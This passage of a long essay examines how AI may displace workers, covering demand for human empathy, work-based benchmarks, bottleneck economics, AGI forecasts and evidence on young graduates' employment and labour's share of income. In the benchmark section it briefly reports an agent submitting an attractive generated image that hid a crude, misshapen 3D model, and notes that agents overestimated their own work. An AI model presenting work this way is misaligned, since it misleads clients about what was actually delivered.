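None of this shows which service people would choose. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested this in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Participants imagined a painful situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from one of two accurately labelled decks, "human" or "AI". They chose the human deck 57% of the time in the first study, 58% in the second and 62% in the third.

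People somewhat preferred the human source, even though they rated the AI's replies higher. In the first study, where students wrote the human replies, the AI led by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. In the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people whose writing had scored well, the AI's lead fell to about a fifth of a point.

A preference of about 60 to 40 is modest, and the participants paid nothing for it. An hour with a counsellor costs far more than an hour with a chatbot, and some people who would pick the human card for free would not pay the difference. The experiments by Rubin and colleagues measure demand better because choosing a person meant a longer wait. Some participants would rather wait days or weeks for a person's reply than get a chatbot's at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.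 Even so, this kind of demand protects only some jobs, since few people look for sympathy when they have a tax return prepared.

### Believing that a machine understands

These experiments show the effect of people's beliefs about who wrote something, but they don't test the effect of understanding itself. This is especially clear in the study by Rubin and colleagues, where AI wrote every reply, so whatever understanding it had or lacked was the same under both labels. Participants valued the replies differently depending on who they believed had written them.

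In the labour market, too, mistaken beliefs about whether chatbots understand could affect who gets work. If chatbots really understood grief but hardly anyone believed it, clients who wanted understanding would go on paying human counsellors. Many of those clients would switch to chatbots if most people were convinced that chatbots understood grief, and counsellors would lose work even if the chatbots understood nothing.

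*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* suggests that attitudes towards AI that expresses empathy can improve as people get used to it. But someone could warm to a chatbot without believing that it has a mind, or believe that it has experiences of some kind without thinking that it cares about her.

If more people came to believe that chatbots have minds, the demand for human sympathy could weaken. But the same belief could also slow displacement, since people who thought models could suffer might want to limit the work that companies give them. Either effect could occur even if the belief were false.

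People may want real sympathy, not just the belief that they are getting it. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* similarly argues that a mother's empathy doesn't lose its value when her child fails to recognise it. That seems right, and it means that a client who pays for a caring listener and gets an unfeeling machine has lost something, even if she never finds out. But the counsellor she would otherwise have hired loses the work whether or not the machine understands, because customers' spending depends on what they believe they are getting.

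### Someone to hold responsible

Other buyers want a person who will answer for mistakes. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* argues that when medical advice requires clinical judgment, patients must be able to identify a responsible professional. Some laws go further. A 2025 Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but forbids AI to conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions.

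Much of what clients want from whoever is responsible for the work is compensation if something goes wrong. A company can owe them that without having a mind, though moral blame may well require one. A software firm could accept liability for its model's errors by contract and add the expected losses to its price. Licensing rules don't test for understanding in Searle's sense either. A model couldn't get a licence in Illinois even if it truly understood its patients, and a state could change its law to license models without requiring understanding.

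Such rules can block displacement completely if they reserve the whole service for people, but they protect far fewer jobs if they require only a signature. If an accountant has to approve each set of accounts while a model prepares them, the firm still needs an accountant, but the law doesn't limit how many sets one accountant may approve in a day or set a minimum number of junior staff to prepare them.

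## Which abilities decide how large the disruption is

When a model prepares a client's accounts, the accountant who signs them has to decide how closely to read them. If the model handles odd cases as well as routine ones, she can skim the accounts and sign for a hundred clients. If it occasionally records a loan as income, she has to check every figure, and the firm saves little. Her workload therefore depends on whether the model understands accounting in the sense of being competent at it. General intelligence, in the sense of breadth of ability, matters too. A system will change many jobs if it can do one part of each, and could replace the people who hold them if it can do every part.

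People who say that a model "doesn't really understand the work" may therefore be making a sound economic point, if they mean that it will fail on unfamiliar cases. To fully replace a worker, a model would also have to learn on the job, complete long tasks and do every part of the job. Tests built from paid work reveal more about these abilities than professional exams, which reveal little.

### Tests built from paid work

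Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork. Its developers collected 550 projects from experienced freelancers and kept the 240 that met their standards. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's.

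The best score rose from 2.5% to about 16% between the index's launch in October 2025 and July 2026. The Center for AI Safety first gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 16.1% and later revised it to 15.8%. The first score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. If Fable had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

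Better models explain only part of the rise. Early agents had only an hour for each project and lacked much of the software they needed, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Fable had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the developers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so the models have probably improved a lot too.

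OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, covers a much wider range of office work, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. A task might be to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment buyer or to answer a question about a government savings plan. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. Mercor's APEX-Agents has tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the model must find the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham compared the three tests in February 2026.

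| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | 74% (wins and ties) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 29 hours | 4% |

None of these percentages is the share of jobs that a model could do. Taken alone, the first row might have led someone to expect models to replace most office workers within months, and the last row might have led them to dismiss the models. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video and sound, where they are weaker.

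Agents' Last Exam is another attempt to cover a broad range of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that this test and GDPval choose their fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations. They argue that a test of leading models should focus on work where those models are worth their price, since many tasks already aren't worth the cost of Claude Fable 5.2. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. GDPx is a sensible way to compare the most expensive models, but it is less useful for estimating disruption across an economy, because few people design chips and a much cheaper model might do a lot of ordinary office work.

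Epoch AI's test of its own jobs is more like a trial period for a new employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research on data centres. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had only one attempt and no help. The researchers concluded that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". The newer models that Hong tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short.

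### Coping with unfamiliar cases

The models in Epoch's October test did best on well-defined work, such as programming and data analysis. They did worse when they had to decide what would count as a good result. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. If a model can handle only the well-defined part of a job, a person still has to define that part.

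How much these failures cost depends partly on whether an employer can predict them. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each freelance project and succeeded on about one in six. A client who couldn't predict which projects it would complete might spend as much as $150 / 0.158, or about $950, per success. That is more than the average freelancer's fee, even before the cost of inspecting the failures. If the client could predict this, they would spend at most $150 on each project Fable could do and send the rest to freelancers. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the actual cost per success without prediction would be below $950, but it would still be higher than with prediction.

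Among the failed projects of the first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. A client would spot most of these in a minute. Other failures take skill to find. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a client would have discovered only by opening the model.

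The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate this checking. It built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them, and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer track progress, but a firm that relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work. To check a 3D model properly, a judge has to operate the design software, which current agents do poorly.

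### Learning on the job

Most new employees make mistakes that they no longer make a year later. Suppose a new bookkeeper gets 10% of unusual entries wrong in her first month and 2% by the end of the year, while a model gets 5% wrong throughout. An employer who compared them only in her first month would underestimate her value.

Epoch's graphic design task gives a hint of the difference. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the organisation's charts, but it still produced a graph cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple, clean one. The designer had presumably spent months getting feedback from colleagues, while the model had one attempt and no feedback, so the result doesn't show how well the model would respond to correction. But an employer choosing between them would care about the finished chart, and would be paying the designer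 partly for her practice.

Most employees know a lot that nobody has written down for them, such as which rules their manager really cares about. Freelance projects depend less on this knowledge, since a freelancer often starts with only the client's brief. Tests that supply everything in the instructions can't show whether a model would learn what is left unwritten.

Developers can also teach a model a job by paying people to record themselves doing it and using the recordings in the next round of training, as theahura (2026) suggests in *AI is not a normal technology*. This could work well for preparing tax returns, because the same lessons would be useful to thousands of firms. It would work less well for one client's unusual preferences, which are hardly worth a training run and may be something the firm wants to keep private.

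Models that could learn efficiently from their own work would have a large advantage over people, because developers can copy a model along with what it has learned, while a person has to teach others what she knows. If a thousand copies each worked for a month and could pool what they learned, each would have the benefit of more than 80 years of work. Models now mostly lack the ability to learn from their work this way, and gaining it could greatly increase the displacement of workers.

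### Carrying a long task through

Small error rates compound over a long task. If a model independently gets each of n steps right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is pⁿ. Over 100 steps, that is about 37% when p = 0.99 and about 90% when p = 0.999. A model that is almost always right at each step can therefore be too unreliable to do the whole task alone, and a small improvement at each step can make it useful.

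Real workers, though, notice and fix mistakes. If a check after each step repairs four out of five errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% and the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises to about 82%. The critic that reviewed drafts in the Remote Labor Index applied this principle by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. The first agent then revised until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents overestimated the quality of their own work.

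On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as the time a project would take a person increased. They should have fallen if long tasks were hard only because errors add up. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at jobs people do more quickly, such as transcribing music. Task length seems to be a better guide to success in programming, and Anthropic's figures for Claude also showed lower success on longer tasks. So an employer can't assume that machines will take over the short tasks in a job first.

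Games offer a cleaner test of long sequences of decisions, because the rules stay the same. In Slay the Spire, a strategy game, the player builds a deck of cards over many battles, and an early choice can cause a defeat much later. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Models can now keep going for a long time without help, but they still do much worse than experts when the game leaves little room for error.

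### Why the last part of a job matters so much

Suppose a model takes over 80% of the hours in a job and does that part instantly, while the other 20% stays the same. A worker who used to spend 40 hours on each case now spends eight, so she can finish five cases in the time that one used to take. Her output can't rise any further, however good the model becomes at its own part, and the firm still needs her for every case. Economists call the remaining work a bottleneck. If automation makes a share s of the hours k times faster, output per worker rises by a factor of

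1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

When k is very large, this is close to 1 / (1 − s), which is 5 if s is 0.8. If the worker also has to spend eight hours checking the model's part of each case, her output rises to only 2.5 times its original level.

| Share of hours automated | Highest output per worker | Workers needed for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times | 100 |
| 50% | 2 times | 50 |
| 80% | 5 times | 20 |
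| 99% | 100 times | 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 0 |

A bottleneck keeps people in a job, but the number of people depends on demand, as it did for the translation agency. *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the effect on employment therefore depends on the economy as well as the technology.

The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly sales react to price. If labour is the only cost and the price falls to a fifth, sales rise by a factor of 5^ε and employment changes by a factor of 5^(ε − 1). If ε is 0.5, a firm with 100 workers keeps about 45; if it is 1, the firm keeps all 100, and if it is 1.5, the firm needs about 224. But once automation covers the whole job, extra demand brings back no workers, because machines can meet it.

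The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, work that requires direct contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge. Like GDPval, it gives the agent all the necessary information at the start. Brand and Burnham note that people usually have to ask what a client wants, respond to comments and follow their company's policies. They conclude that even very high scores wouldn't mean models could do whole professions. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning it, handing it to AI and checking the results, as many programmers already do.

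Programming also shows how checking can become the bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays Ars Technica's report of a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains.

The list of things models can't do is getting shorter. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. A model could therefore fully meet his definition and still leave some work in most jobs that only a person can do.

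### If machines could do every part

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models what would happen without any bottleneck. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity. As technology improves, machines take over increasingly complex tasks. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough very complex work remains, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than the economy builds the equipment and other capital they need to be productive elsewhere.

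Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and models what happens as computing power grows. In the model, machines eventually do all the work that is essential for growth, though people may keep some of the work that the economy could grow without. Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, because no employer would pay a person much more than that.

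A simplified version shows what happens to workers' share of income. Suppose that all human labour produces as much as H units of computing power, and that the economy has C units of actual computing power. If each unit produces A, then

output = A(C + H), and labour's share = H / (C + H)

Workers receive half of all income when C equals H, and 1% when C is 99 times H. Their total pay is still AH, so in this version they are no poorer than before, but almost all the growth goes to whoever owns the computers.

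Wages fare worse in Korinek and Suh's model than in this simple calculation, but in both, people lose the bargaining power that comes from doing something machines can't. Losing that power is a much larger change than a fivefold rise in output per worker.

### Would adoption take years or decades?

Some forecasters think such machines could arrive very soon. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

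Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is already making the company's progress about 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They then projected several trends forward. A linear projection of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, pointed to the second half of 2027, and one based on how much faster staff say AI makes them pointed to mid-2028.

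These forecasts depend heavily on a rough estimate for one company. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up from all causes were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Automating AI research is also different from automating every office job, though the forecasters expect the first to lead quickly to the second because automated researchers would build better AI.

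Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the change will be much slower in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, according to the review of their assumptions in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. In slides based on the essay and sharing its title, Narayanan separates new capabilities from the later stages in which companies build products, early users try them and everyone else adapts. A benchmark can show that a model is capable, but not that anyone has built a useful product with it.

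*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) restates the view that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of progress in capabilities will. This seems compatible with the AI Futures Project's forecast, which is about what AI will be able to do. A model could become capable of all office work in 2027 while most offices continued to employ people for years.

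The two sides also disagree about abilities. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) calls some attempts to automate all human labour deeply unpromising for technical as well as economic reasons. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says that its framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Lifland and colleagues predict such a discontinuity. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously, but denies that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

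theahura thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything that people can. If it will, he says, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. That goes too far. Customers may still want a person, a law may require one, and in Restrepo's model some people keep working even though machines could replace them. But theahura is right that ability and adoption aren't separate questions, because a sufficiently able system could do much of the work of adoption itself. It could connect old databases, rewrite procedures, test the results and train the staff.

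The formula for bottlenecks applies here too. Suppose a hospital needs five years to adopt a new system: three for technical work and reorganisation, and two for approvals and monitoring how patients do. AI that made the first part ten times faster would cut the total to 2.3 years. Even if AI made that part instant, the hospital would still need two years. An online shop with no regulator and no patients to monitor might complete the whole change in a few weeks.

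## What has happened to jobs and productivity so far

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists now have about four years of payrolls, surveys and tax records to search for its effects. Because they can't observe what would have happened without language models, most of them compare jobs by "exposure", an estimate of how much of a job's work a model could do or speed up. If models are displacing workers, highly exposed jobs should have done worse since late 2022 than less exposed ones.

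Other changes at the same time make this comparison less reliable. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies ended their pandemic hiring spree. Programmers and other office workers would probably have had a harder time even without chatbots.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using the records of firms that stayed ADP clients from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month.

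They found no mass displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would stand at 1.10 times their starting level instead of 0.89, so the shortfall is

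1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19%. More experienced workers show no comparable gap. That counts against some rival explanations, since a collapse in demand for software should have hurt programmers of 45 as well as those of 23. It doesn't rule them out, because firms that are worried about money often stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone.

The 16% decline that many people still quote comes from the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. That figure was adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so it isn't directly comparable with the newer figure of 19%. By the newer and simpler measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, the three economists acknowledge that the adjusted estimate still shows a decline but now depends more on how they set up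 the calculation.

The difference in young people's employment between the most and least exposed occupations came from hiring. Employers mostly didn't dismiss young workers to make room for AI. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least. A firm can shrink its junior staff by a tenth by not replacing people who leave, so displacement can occur even if no one can identify a worker whom AI replaced.

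Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to study how people use AI in each occupation. In some conversations the user hands over a task, and in others the model helps the user do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing over tasks. Among workers in their forties, employment was slightly higher in occupations where people used AI more for help. Interest rates seem unlikely to produce this pattern. But Claude itself classified the conversations, and its users may not be typical of their occupations.

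The study is weakest on education. The economists compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then checked whether other differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

| Difference taken into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
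| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three included, the 95% confidence interval is −8.0 ± 1.96 × 5.7, or about −19 to +3 points, which includes zero.

How much this weakens the case for AI depends on why education matters. If employers have become less keen to hire new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, adjusting for education correctly removes a false signal. But if models threaten graduate jobs because they are good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure, and the unadjusted gap is closer to the truth. We can't tell from the payroll records which explanation is right.

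Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. By November 2022 the exposed jobs were back to roughly their earlier relative position, so the later fall is more than a return to normal. The gap is also larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused. That seems right, because the drop in junior hiring at these firms is well documented, but AI could account for most of it or rather little.

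### What became of the graduates

A would-be programmer who takes a job in a restaurant disappears from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, avoid this problem by classifying graduates by what they studied. They define the exposure of a degree subject m as

Eₘ = Σₒ sₘₒ eₒ

where sₘₒ is the share of the subject's recent graduates who worked in occupation o, and eₒ is that occupation's exposure. Suppose 60% of accounting graduates became accountants, with an exposure of 0.8, and the rest took jobs with an exposure of 0.3. The exposure of an accounting degree would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The shares come from the years before language models spread, so a graduate's later bad luck can't change them.

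Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports on a study in which economists sorted subjects into ten groups by exposure to AI and followed graduates through administrative records. Graduates in the most exposed subjects, which include computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering, were five percentage points less likely to find initial employment than before ChatGPT, and their initial earnings were 13% lower. The earnings loss is similar to that of people who graduate into a large recession. About half of it came from lower earnings within the industries that usually employ these graduates, and the rest from a shift into lower-paid industries such as restaurants and retail. The losses shrank as graduates got further into their careers but remained substantial.

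This helps explain why the payroll study found hardly any effect on base pay. ADP's figures record what employers pay the people they hire, so they don't measure the loss to someone who trained for an office job and ended up waiting tables.

### Three studies that find little or nothing

If so many graduates are struggling, it should show up in the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for it in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official American rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. They focused on June, July and August, when many new graduates enter the job market and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

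Unemployment in this group didn't jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the four previous summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. The official rate leaves out most people who haven't looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate still didn't rise significantly in 2026.

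The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has looked for AI's effects on the whole workforce. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also tracks the "occupational mix", the share of all workers in each occupation, which should shift if machines take over some kinds of work. The mix still hadn't clearly changed with AI's arrival. A year earlier, the lab had found a pattern similar to that of the early years of the personal computer and the internet, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

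The third study is *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. Unemployment has risen over the past three years for young workers both with and without degrees. Graduates are much more likely to have jobs exposed to AI, so *Class of 2026* treats the rise in both groups as a sign that AI probably isn't behind the weak job market.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI has caused a general jobs crisis, but they are weaker evidence against damage to a smaller group. Suppose 5% of graduates in the most exposed subjects missed out on a job because of AI, and no one else was affected. If those subjects produce a tenth of all graduates, the overall graduate employment rate would fall by only half a percentage point, which a household survey could easily miss. Three of Fairlie and Wu's four comparison summers also came after ChatGPT's release. If the damage began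 in 2023, as graduate records suggest, it would already be present in most of the summers they compared with 2026.

The think tank's argument assumes that young workers without degrees show what would have happened without AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between more and less exposed young workers in jobs that don't require a degree. The rise in both groups suggests a cause broader than AI, though AI could still be contributing.

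### How hiring can slow without a rise in unemployment

Unemployment depends on how quickly people lose jobs as well as on how quickly they find them. Let s be the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f the share of unemployed people who find work. Ignoring people who enter or leave the workforce, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

If s is 1.5% and f is 30%, unemployment is about 4.8%. If both fall by a fifth, to 1.2% and 24%, unemployment stays at about 4.8%, but the average job search lasts 4.2 months instead of 3.3. Job seekers are then worse off, even though people with jobs are safer. The payroll study found roughly this combination, with both hiring and departures falling since 2022.

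*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, makes the same point about office work in general. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published it with RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise its findings in an Axios article, *1m+ missing jobs*. America has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. The report's researchers attribute the shortfall to employers not hiring people in the first place, rather than to layoffs.

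The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. A simple count is more informative. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

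Some people who would have got these jobs never show up as unemployed. Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students do when they have an offer before graduating. Layoffs and slower job-finding among the unemployed were smaller factors. If most of the people who missed out on such offers had given up looking but still wanted work, Fairlie and Wu's wider measure should have detected them. It is more likely that they took jobs in the kinds of restaurants and shops that appear in the graduates' records, or went on to further study.

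However, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Again, this is because people take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose their old ones faster. This seems to conflict with the Dallas economists' finding that slower job-finding wasn't the main problem. But they wrote earlier, when the payroll study put the decline at 13%, and finding work may have become harder since.

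Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, estimated in *Aggregate or Structural?* how much of the general slowdown in job-finding comes from exposed workers. They grouped people by how firmly attached they are to the workforce and by whether their occupation has above-average exposure, then tracked how quickly each group left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. The rate fell most for firmly attached workers in exposed occupations. But this group is a small share of the unemployed, so it accounts for at most a third of the overall decline. Less exposed workers account for about half.

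They conclude that AI drives the part of the decline specific to firmly attached workers, but their evidence is too weak for so firm a conclusion. Their exposure scores date from 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and they found that a similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s. They attribute that gap to personal computers, but the dot-com crash also put many office workers out of work in those years. The one-third figure is best read as an upper limit on AI's contribution through this group.

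The findings conflict less once we allow for the size of the groups. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022, and employment there fell by 11%. Multiplying these gives

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006

or at most about 0.6% of all jobs. Yale's analysis of the whole workforce could hardly detect a change of that size, though for a 23-year-old looking for a first job it is a serious matter.

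### Customer service

Customer service is a useful case because much of the work is reading or listening to complaints and replying, which a chatbot can do too. It was also one of the first kinds of work where companies tried language models on a large scale.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in the most exposed occupations, such as customer service and software development, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while that of older workers rose by 6% to 9%. Charts of their data published by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, show the same split by age within customer service. If companies had wanted chatbots to take over the whole job, one might have expected employment of older representatives to fall too.

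The economists suggest that the difference between codified and tacit knowledge explains this. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach from a text, such as a refund policy. Tacit knowledge is what people learn through practice, such as how to sense that a customer asking about a late parcel is about to cancel her account. Beginners rely mostly on codified knowledge, and a company can include its refund policy in a model's instructions. In the revised payroll study, young people's employment fell in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge.

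Codified knowledge is also what Searle's man has in his rulebook. The experienced representatives seem to have kept their jobs because they have competence that the rulebook leaves out. A longer rulebook, or a model that learned from each call, could threaten their jobs too.

Experience may also protect people less in this kind of work than in others. In the November 2025 version of the payroll study, the gap between more and less exposed workers extended to age 40 in occupations where few people have degrees, which include many customer service jobs.

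The evidence is less clear for people who write for a living. Initial earnings fell by an average of 13% for graduates in a group of subjects that includes journalism, but the group also includes computer science and engineering, and newspapers were cutting staff long before ChatGPT.

### Productivity and labour's share of income

If models were taking over a lot of work, the economy should be producing more for each hour people work. Output per hour at American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This means it rose by about 0.9% in the quarter, and would rise by 3.6% if it kept up that pace for a year. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which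 is close to the average since the 1940s.

Labour's share of income looks more dramatic. It is the part of the value businesses produce that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the second quarter it was 52.8%, the lowest ever, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level*. The series starts in 1947, as Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, points out. It has probably fallen further since. If workers earn W an hour for H hours and businesses sell output Y at price P, then

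labour's share = WH / PY = (WH / Y) / P

The part in brackets is the labour cost per unit of output, which fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter. Unless businesses' prices fell by at least as much, labour's share went down again.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts that labour's share of income falls when machines take over tasks. But the share also falls if companies raise prices faster than wages, or if very profitable industries that employ few people grow faster than the rest. It had been falling slowly since about 2000, two decades before chatbots could have contributed.

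Productivity is no easier to interpret. If a firm hires no one because its managers fear a recession, but still sells 3% more, its output per hour rises by about 3% without any help from AI. Another firm might become less productive during the six months it spends rebuilding its procedures around a language model. The national figure combines these firms, and the third-quarter release included no explanation for the rise.

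The figures do limit how much AI can have contributed so far. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66% over ten years comes to less than 0.07 points a year, which is too small to detect in figures that vary so much from quarter to quarter. Anthropic's first estimate, which it later halved, was an extra 1.8 points a year. With total growth at 2.1%, AI can't yet be adding that much unless all other sources of growth together contribute only 0.3 points.

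### What job figures can tell us about minds

Economists did all this research using payrolls, surveys and a list of tasks, without needing to ask whether language models understand anything. Philosophers still dispute that question, but if AI caused even part of the fall in junior hiring, it has already changed some people's working lives.

It would be a mistake to go the other way and treat the job figures as evidence about understanding as a mental state. A fact counts as evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Let D be the fall in hiring, U the claim that models understand in Searle's sense, and B everything about how the models behave and what they cost. If the argument from output is right, then

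P(D | B and U) = P(D | B and not U)

so once we know what the models can do and at what price, the fall in hiring tells us nothing more about U.

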